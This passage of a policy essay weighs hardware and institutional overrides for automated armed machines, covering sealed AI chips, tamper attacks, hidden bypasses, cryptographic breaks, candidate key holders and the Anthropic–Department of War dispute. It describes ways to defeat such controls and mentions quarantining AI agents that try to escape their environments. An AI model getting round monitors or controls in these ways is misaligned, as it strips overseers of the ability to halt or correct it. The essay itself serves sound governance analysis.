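*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious version for the chips that train and run advanced AI. Each AI chip would share a sealed case with a second processor, which would monitor all data entering and leaving and could block forbidden uses. Tampering with the case would erase the secret keys and might also blow tiny fuses to ruin the AI chip. A separate circuit would control this response so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The designs would be public so that rival states could inspect them. Control of the rules could be given to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states, and some actions could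 require several states' approval.

Under the proposal, the second processor would stop the AI chip from working unless it received a software update at regular intervals, such as every three months. The people in charge could change the interval. Patrol machines could use the same arrangement, with holders outside the ministry approving each update.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests certifying the second processor much as laboratories already certify security modules under FIPS 140-3, an American standard. A certificate would show the court that experts had tested the design, but it could not guarantee that the factory built every chip to that design.

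Similar ideas are already in use for software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA platform that confines AI agents to restricted environments and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave. Separate hardware is a good defence against an agent that can only send data, but a much weaker one against the owner of the building, who can unplug the hardware.

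### An owner with a workshop

An interior minister has thousands of identical machines, trained technicians and years to experiment. If opening the first fifty chips destroys them, he can order replacements.

Sealed chips have a discouraging record. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company published an attack called TEE.fail. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read signals passing between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered secret keys that Intel's chips use for remote attestation. An attacker with such a key can make false software look genuine. The attack needs physical access, which a ministry always has, and Intel and AMD do not promise protection against physical attacks. Keeping the memory inside the sealed case, as Petrie and colleagues propose, would stop this attack but not all others.

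The ministry may not need to break the chip. It could leave the chip intact and responding correctly to the court's queries, but add a circuit that keeps the motors powered when the chip signals to cut them off. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem when they consider putting their hardware in military drones. They write that making sure nobody could swap it out during a conflict is "a very difficult problem".

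Designers can make the robot harder to run without the chip. They could put the motor controls inside the sealed case, or encrypt the robot's AI model so that only the sealed chip can decrypt it. A technician who removed the chip would then have a robot that couldn't walk or recognise a door. Given enough time, the ministry could buy or develop a replacement model and controls.

An owner with unlimited time can defeat any of these designs, but the designs can make the job slow and visible. Suppose refitting a machine takes four hours, and the ministry has 100 trusted technicians who each work eight hours a day. They can refit 200 machines a day, so the whole force of 20,000 would take 100 days, but the 1,000 that might be enough for a coup would take only five. If independent inspectors opened 50 randomly chosen machines each month, they would have a 92% chance of finding at least one refitted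 machine once 1,000 had been altered. The minister would therefore try to finish between inspections, hide the altered machines or keep the inspectors out. If the law allowed renewal to be withheld when inspection was refused, the unaltered machines would soon halt, but the refitted ones would keep running.

A minister who controls the purchase can best disable an override before delivery, by asking the manufacturer to build a hidden bypass into every machine. Attestation won't reveal the bypass if the manufacturer puts it outside the chip. To find it, the court's experts would need access to the designs and the factory as well as the finished machines.

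### When the mathematics fails

Events in late 2026 showed that a mathematical discovery could compromise all nine holders at once. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, another AI company. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the affected algorithms or disclose their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the US government's newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies still moved up their own switch to those standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

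A threshold scheme does not protect against a break in the signature algorithm. Every patrol machine holds the court's public key, and if the algorithm were broken badly enough, an attacker could use that key to calculate the secret key or forge signatures without robbing, bribing or threatening any judge. FROST uses elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break whether or not the companies' findings affect it.

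Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) had urged owners of the most sensitive American systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It warned that after buying a device, they might find it difficult or impossible to update its root of trust, the hardware on which all its later checks depend, or the signatures that protect its built-in software. It told owners to plan to replace equipment where necessary and to buy systems with enough spare memory and processing power for future algorithms. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new American national security purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

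Experts disagreed about how alarming this was. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) quotes Keenan Skelly, founder of the security firm Divergent Labs, as saying that "nobody broke RSA", one of the most common cryptographic systems. But Skelly singled out devices whose cryptography is fixed at the factory, because their owners cannot update it and have to replace the whole device. A sealed stop that nobody can alter would be such a device, and a fleet of armed machines fitted with one might serve for twenty years.

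The newer standards may not last either. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) examined a separate attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the post-quantum standards. A court might well choose ML-DSA, a signature scheme, for its stop. The attack is nowhere near practical, since it needs a large quantum computer and far more than 2^1000 operations, but CIRG expected others to improve it soon. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had announced a much stronger attack on HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme, though it affected no system in use.

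CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics, and systems whose schemes can be replaced quickly. A hybrid stop would work only with two valid signatures, one from each scheme, so a forger would have to break both. Rightful holders could still make both signatures even if one scheme were broken. The main drawbacks are longer messages and more software to check.

A stop command could also use signatures built only from hash functions, whose security rests on simpler assumptions. These signatures are large, and some types allow only a limited number per key, but this hardly matters for a key used for tests and emergencies. It is hard for several people to produce one hash-based signature together, so nine judges would probably need nine separate keys.

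An override that must last for decades needs a way to change its algorithms, but an attacker could use the same mechanism. Whoever can install a new signature check can install one that accepts every signature, or one that rejects the court's. Leaving old algorithms in place for convenience is dangerous too. In 2015 researchers described the FREAK and Logjam attacks, which forced some secure web connections to fall back to weak encryption that many servers still supported because of American export rules from the 1990s.

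Manufacturers could install several spare keys in each machine, each for a different algorithm, and let the override's holders move down the list but never back up. Changing algorithms would then require no new software, and nobody could return the machines to a broken one. But an attacker who broke the current algorithm might move the machines down the list until the spares ran out, so each move should require signatures from both the current key and the next one. It's also possible that by 2040 no algorithm on a list chosen in 2027 will be trustworthy.

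After that, someone has to approve new software. With sole approval, the court could take control of the machines, or the ministry could delete the stop. Requiring both to approve prevents these abuses but lets either one block a necessary repair. A minister who wanted the stop gone could refuse to replace a broken algorithm, then cite the danger of forged orders as a reason to switch the stop off.

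## Who would hold the key

Threshold schemes, sealed chips and public logs all depend on the people with the key using it at the right moment and otherwise leaving it alone. A country choosing those people should ask four questions about each candidate. Can the ruler appoint, dismiss, bribe or arrest them? Can they act within hours? Can they find out what the machines are doing, and tell a coup from a riot? And how much harm could they do if they turned against the state? Every candidate does badly on at least one of these tests.

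### Courts

Judges already decide whether a government has broken the law, and in many countries the government cannot easily dismiss them. In the *Federalist* essays, Alexander Hamilton called the judiciary the least dangerous branch because it had "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and relied on the executive to enforce its rulings. A stop would give judges one power they could use without the executive's help, but they could not use it to order an arrest or seize a building.

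A ruler with enough votes in the legislature can replace the judges. In 2004 Venezuela's governing party enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats with its supporters. On 1 May 2021, the day El Salvador's new legislature first met, President Nayib Bukele's party dismissed all five judges of the constitutional chamber and installed others that night. The new judges ruled four months later that Bukele could run for re-election. A ruler would have even more reason to take over a court that could halt the police.

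Courts are also slow. They normally wait for somebody to bring a case, then hear both sides and give reasons for their decision. American federal courts may decide only actual disputes, so their judges could not halt the patrol machines on their own initiative.

A specialised court can be quicker. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance, has eleven judges, at least three of whom must live within 20 miles of Washington. But it usually hears only from the government, and it refused about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. Its defenders say officials withdraw or amend weak applications before the judges rule. But a court that learned about the patrol machines only from the interior ministry would struggle to know when to stop them.

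Judges may also accept a false claim of military necessity. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast on the army's word that they were a security threat. Officials had kept the court from seeing intelligence reports that contradicted the army.

### Legislatures

Legislators are more used to making quick political decisions than judges are, and there are too many of them to arrest quietly. South Korea's Assembly voted down martial law within hours. But the ruler's party often has a majority, and in a parliamentary system the government normally depends on one. A legislature could let a minority, such as a third of its members, trigger the stop, but the opposition could then halt the police over an ordinary budget dispute.

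A ruler can also keep a legislature from meeting. President Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's Congress in April 1992 and sent troops to surround it. In July 2021 President Kais Saied suspended Tunisia's parliament, and soldiers kept its speaker out of the building. Neither parliament could have voted for a stop in its own chamber. A legislature that the ruler's party doesn't control is therefore better suited to renewing the machines' authorization, which lapses if members cannot meet, than to ordering a stop.

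### Suppliers, allies and the public

A manufacturer understands the machines better than any judge and could halt them in minutes. But it answers to its owners, who want to keep selling to the government. The ruler can threaten to cancel its contracts or buy from a more obedient competitor. A manufacturer that could install new software might also take command of the machines itself.

If an ally held the key, the ruler could not arrest the officials who controlled it. But the ally might put its own interests first, preferring a friendly dictator to a hostile elected government or threatening to halt the police during a trade dispute. The argument over a possible kill switch in the F-35 shows that buyers quickly worry about such dependence, even when nobody can find a switch.

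International bodies are supposed to be more impartial, but any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could veto a stop to protect a friendly ruler. A court avoids the veto but takes longer. On 26 February 2022 Ukraine asked the International Court of Justice to order Russia to halt its invasion. The court did so 18 days later, which is fast for such a court, but Russia kept fighting. A technical stop would have given the order some force, though few powerful states would let a foreign court install one.

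Citizens cannot all share one secret key, because a key known to 30 million people would not stay secret. Each citizen could hold a separate key, as Estonians do on their identity cards, and the machines could halt once a million people had signed. But the state issues the cards, so a ruler might invent citizens to sign a renewal of the machines' authorization, or cut off the internet to keep real citizens from signing a stop order. Collecting signatures also takes time. In 2024 a petition to South Korea's National Assembly for President Yoon's impeachment took about two weeks to collect a million. A single flaw can also affect everyone's keys. In 2017 Estonia suspended the digital certificates on about 760,000 cards after researchers found a weakness in the chips.

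The table assumes that each holder has a stop and nothing more.

| Key holder | Independence from the ruler | Speed | Ability to judge the facts | Danger if it turns on the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Good until the ruler packs it | Days to months | Good on law, but relies on others for facts | Could paralyse a government it opposes |
| Legislature | Poor if the ruler's party controls it | Hours, if members can meet | Knows the politics, but divides by party | Could halt the police to win a political fight |
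| Supplier | Poor, because the government is its customer | Minutes | Knows the machines, not the situation | Could demand better terms |
| Ally or international body | Good, unless it favours the ruler | Hours for an ally, weeks for most international bodies | Relies on diplomats and spies | Could halt the force before a war |
| Citizens | Good, if the ruler cannot invent voters | Days to weeks | See events on the street, but also hear rumours | A large minority could halt lawful policing |

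### The guardianship dilemma

Political scientists have long studied a similar problem with armies, which they call the guardianship dilemma. An army strong enough to protect the state is also strong enough to threaten it. A ruler can reduce that threat by keeping his guards weak, but this leaves him less protected from everyone else. In the year 193, the Praetorian Guard, which was supposed to protect Rome's emperors, murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder.

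Automation seems to solve the dilemma for the ruler, because machines that obey him can be strong without threatening to overthrow him. It makes the problem worse for everyone else, because the ruler's guard will now carry out any order. An override brings the dilemma back, with the key holder as the possible threat. If the supreme court can take command of the patrol machines, the judges become a new Praetorian Guard, able to seize power by force. If they can only halt the machines, they cannot rule the country by force, but they can still leave it undefended.

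In *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015), McMahon and Slantchev argue that the usual account overlooks how a severe foreign threat can make an army more loyal. Officers who overthrow a government inherit its enemies, so a coup becomes less attractive as those enemies become more dangerous. Disloyalty is more likely when the ruler and the army disagree about how severe the threat is.

The same reasoning applies to a key holder. Judges who believed an invasion was coming would have good reason not to halt their own country's army, since they would suffer from the invasion too. But they might halt it if the ruler saw a real threat and they thought he had invented it. Sharing intelligence with the judges would help, although it would give foreign spies more people to target. A distant ally or a foreign supplier would have less reason to hold back than the judges, because neither would have to live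 under the invaders.

### What Congress holds now

The US Congress can restrain an automated force through hearings, money and law, but it has no technical means of stopping one. Its committees can summon officials and demand documents, usually after the event. It can also cut off funding, as it did in 1973 for American combat in Indochina. The bombing of Cambodia stopped on the deadline, 15 August.

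Recent defence acts deal with autonomous weapons mainly by requiring the Pentagon to report on them. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires it to notify Congress within 30 days of changing its directive on these weapons. The act for 2025 requires regular reports, until the end of 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed. The act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires notice when officials waive the directive's review. It also creates a committee inside the Pentagon to study how the military should handle much more advanced AI. These provisions help Congress find out what the weapons are for but do not let it halt one.

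The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced in March 2026, would go further. It would bar the Pentagon from letting autonomous weapons kill without a person's authorisation, using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or letting AI launch a nuclear weapon. The bill had not become law by September. Lawmakers can also add such limits to the yearly defence authorisation act, which Congress usually completes in December. Either way, the machines would have no built-in mechanism to enforce these legal limits.

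A switch held by Congress might also be unconstitutional. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot reverse an executive decision by its own vote. It has to pass a bill and send it to the president, who may veto it. Many lawyers think this decision invalidated a provision of the 1973 War Powers Resolution that let Congress order troops home without the president's signature. A switch that needed the president's approval would do little to restrain a president, who could veto its use. President Trump vetoed resolutions against American involvement in Yemen's war in 2019 and against hostilities with Iran in 2020, and Congress failed to override either veto.

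Requiring annual renewal may avoid this problem. Congress could authorise automated weapons for one year at a time, and the machines would halt when the year ended unless a new law extended the date. Congress could let the law expire without a vote, so the president would have nothing to veto. The first such law would still need the president's signature or enough votes in Congress to override a veto.

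### Anthropic's two limits

The closest thing to a real test came in 2026, in a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the name the Defense Department has used since September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic allowed uses including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

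Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control. He also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Both limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

From autumn 2025 the department pressed Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and set a deadline of 27 February. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that keeps a company's products out of sensitive government systems. He might instead obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California ruling,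 noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Hegseth formally decided to exclude Anthropic on 3 March, and the department then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

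### What the government feared

In a memo, Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, gave the department's reasons. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude, or change how it behaved, during a military operation. The department would then depend on "a black box controlled by a hostile party", perhaps with hidden biases or backdoors.

Two incidents had increased this worry. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time for permission to exceed one of its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports that this was the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael did not identify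 anything Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use in the operation, and before the exclusion Amodei confirmed that the company did not object to that use.

A phone call for permission would have worked like an order veto, with a private company in place of the court. An army would have good reason to reject such a veto during a battle. But Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the two limits.

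Anthropic told the appeals court that it could not control how the military used Claude and had no "kill switch", according to Miller and Swift (2026). According to the evidence in California, this is because Anthropic hands the model over to the department or one of its main contractors and can't reach, alter or shut it down once it is running. The model stays the same until somebody replaces it. Before that happens, the department and the cloud companies that host Claude run their own tests, which Anthropic doesn't supervise.

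Anthropic held no override in the strict sense, because the department decided whether to install each new version. But Anthropic made those versions, and if it had hidden a change in one, the department would have had to find it by testing, which is difficult with a neural network. The department was more like an air force that needs a foreign supplier's updates and spare parts than an army whose tanks have a remote switch.

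### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had used two statutes. Judge Lin heard the case under the older one, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then the government had largely dropped its argument about backdoors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Judge Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing the company for criticising them in public. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the exclusion to say they were "very close" to a deal.

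The other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (No. 26-1049), concerned a 2018 law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to deny or disrupt its use. On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion, with Judges Katsas and Rao in the majority and Judge Henderson dissenting. The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One such case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

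The majority did not think the lack of a kill switch settled the matter, because Anthropic could shape Claude's behaviour in each new version and the department could not keep using old ones "trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. The majority also considered the company's motives irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Judge Henderson read "manipulate" more narrowly. Because the word appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she thought it meant deliberate subversion and deceit. In her view, the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

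The two rulings can both stand because they apply different definitions. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions about the older statute. But the courts disagreed about why the department had acted. Judge Lin stressed that Hegseth first threatened the label after the dispute had become public. The majority stressed that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it and lost its place only when it refused the contract term (passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

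On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued in its petition that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. The full court had not decided by 20 November. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Meanwhile the exclusion under the 2018 law remained in force.

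### A vulnerability or an open limit

In the government's view, any outside veto over a weapon is a military vulnerability, however good the holder's intentions, because a commander has to know before a battle whether a system will work. At the hearing in May, Judge Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed a brief supporting the government in the appeal. AFPI accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

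On the other reading, a supplier that states its limits openly isn't sabotaging anything. The department knew about both limits, had accepted them for about two years, and could have bought from someone else. Anthropic argued that a saboteur would have signed the new terms and cheated in secret. Lawfare, a website on national security law, concedes that suppliers keep some control over AI because they can update it, but says the same is true of most software that outside companies run for the government. If that control were enough to make a supplier a risk, the secretary could declare almost any software supplier a risk after an ordinary contract dispute.

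Both readings are partly right. An openly stated limit still restricts what an army can do, and an army that discovers this during a war may lose lives. But the restriction is not sabotage, and the department could remedy it simply by ending the contract. The dispute over the label was about whether the government could go further and keep other contractors from using Claude in their government work.

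A stop controlled by a court exists to deny the government the use of its machines. If motive is irrelevant, as the government reads the 2018 law, a manufacturer that added such a stop on its own initiative might meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. A legislature that wanted an override would therefore have to require it by statute and exempt it from procurement rules of this kind.

No court or legislature held a switch in this dispute, and nobody halted anything, so the dispute cannot show whether judges would use a switch well or whether a president would leave it alone. AFPI's complaint about a "private veto" concerned limits set by an unelected company, so it doesn't apply to Congress, whose members are elected. But AFPI's brief also argues that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to both the president and the public, which would exclude Congress and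 the courts.

The dispute does provide evidence about suppliers and courts as possible key holders. Anthropic held to its limits even though it feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. But that didn't preserve the limits, because the department could turn to other companies, just as a ruler who can choose the supplier can choose one without scruples. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

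Judge Lin blocked the exclusion under the older statute 17 days after Anthropic sued, while the D.C. Circuit took 30 days to refuse a temporary block and 200 to reach its final decision. When it refused the block, the D.C. Circuit was unwilling to manage the department's choice of AI technology "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If judges hesitate to interfere with software purchases in wartime, they may hesitate far more before halting an army. A ruler planning to misuse an automated force would then have a reason to start a war, or to claim one had begun.

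### Proposals for an institutional veto

Some democracies already give an institution a say over the use of force, though no technical mechanism enforces it. In Germany the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, must approve armed missions abroad. In an emergency the government may act first, but it must seek approval promptly and end the mission if the Bundestag refuses. The Bundestag can also withdraw its consent later and bring the troops home. In March 1997 German troops evacuated people from Albania's capital under fire, and the Bundestag approved the operation within a week. An automated army could follow a similar rule, with machines that could start an urgent mission but would halt after a week unless parliament signed a renewal.

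Nuclear weapons have prompted more detailed proposals in the United States. In 2018 the political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman suggested that, before any first use, the defence secretary should certify that the order came from the president and the attorney general should certify that it was legal. This would guard against a hasty order, but the president can dismiss both officials. In the same year Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter proposed that the vice-president and the speaker of the House of Representatives should both have to agree. The president cannot dismiss either of them, and officials already keep track of where they are because they are next in line for the presidency. But both may belong to the president's party, and two people are easy to pressure.

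Forethought's court veto does not cover emergencies. A panel drawn from several institutions could hold the key to an emergency stop, and it would be harder to capture than a single court. Suppose three judges, three opposition legislators and three regional governors each hold a share of the key, and any five of them can halt the patrol machines. No institution can halt the machines alone. If a ruler packs the court, he gains three of the nine holders, but the other six can still halt the machines. He would have to win over or detain two of those six to block the stop. The governors would also be far from the capital, where the first arrests would probably take place.

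A panel that includes legislators and governors may not agree in time. Legislators would bring party loyalties, and governors might bargain over unrelated matters. Giving each body a separate power could work better than splitting one key among them. The legislature could renew its consent each year, a court could approve large operations in advance, and the mixed panel could keep the power to stop the system in an emergency. Each body would then have a task that suits how quickly it can act, but three mechanisms would need protection instead of one.

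### The case for leaving control with the government

Critics of all these proposals hold that only the government should be able to stop its machines or restore an earlier version of their software, because it has the best intelligence and answers to voters for losing a war. They add that every further key holder is another person for a foreign spy to bribe. A new software version may also turn out to be faulty in the middle of an operation, when commanders cannot wait for a supplier's permission to restore the old one. Wei and Shu call what is at stake "decision sovereignty".

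This is a strong argument against giving a key to a supplier or an ally. It also holds for accidents, because the ministry needs its own emergency stop button whoever else holds a key. But it fails if the government itself is the danger.

It also treats "the government" as one person. Parliament and the supreme court are part of the same state as the minister, and they get their powers from voters or the constitution. The state could give the key to either of them and still keep it from foreigners and companies.

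Rollback needs more care than its supporters suggest, because a minister who could restore any earlier software might choose a version from before the court's stop existed. Phones guard against a similar trick with a counter in the chip that blocks software older than a certain version. Patrol machines could use such a counter, or keep the stop in separate hardware that a rollback doesn't change. The ministry could then undo a bad update without removing the court's power to halt the machines.
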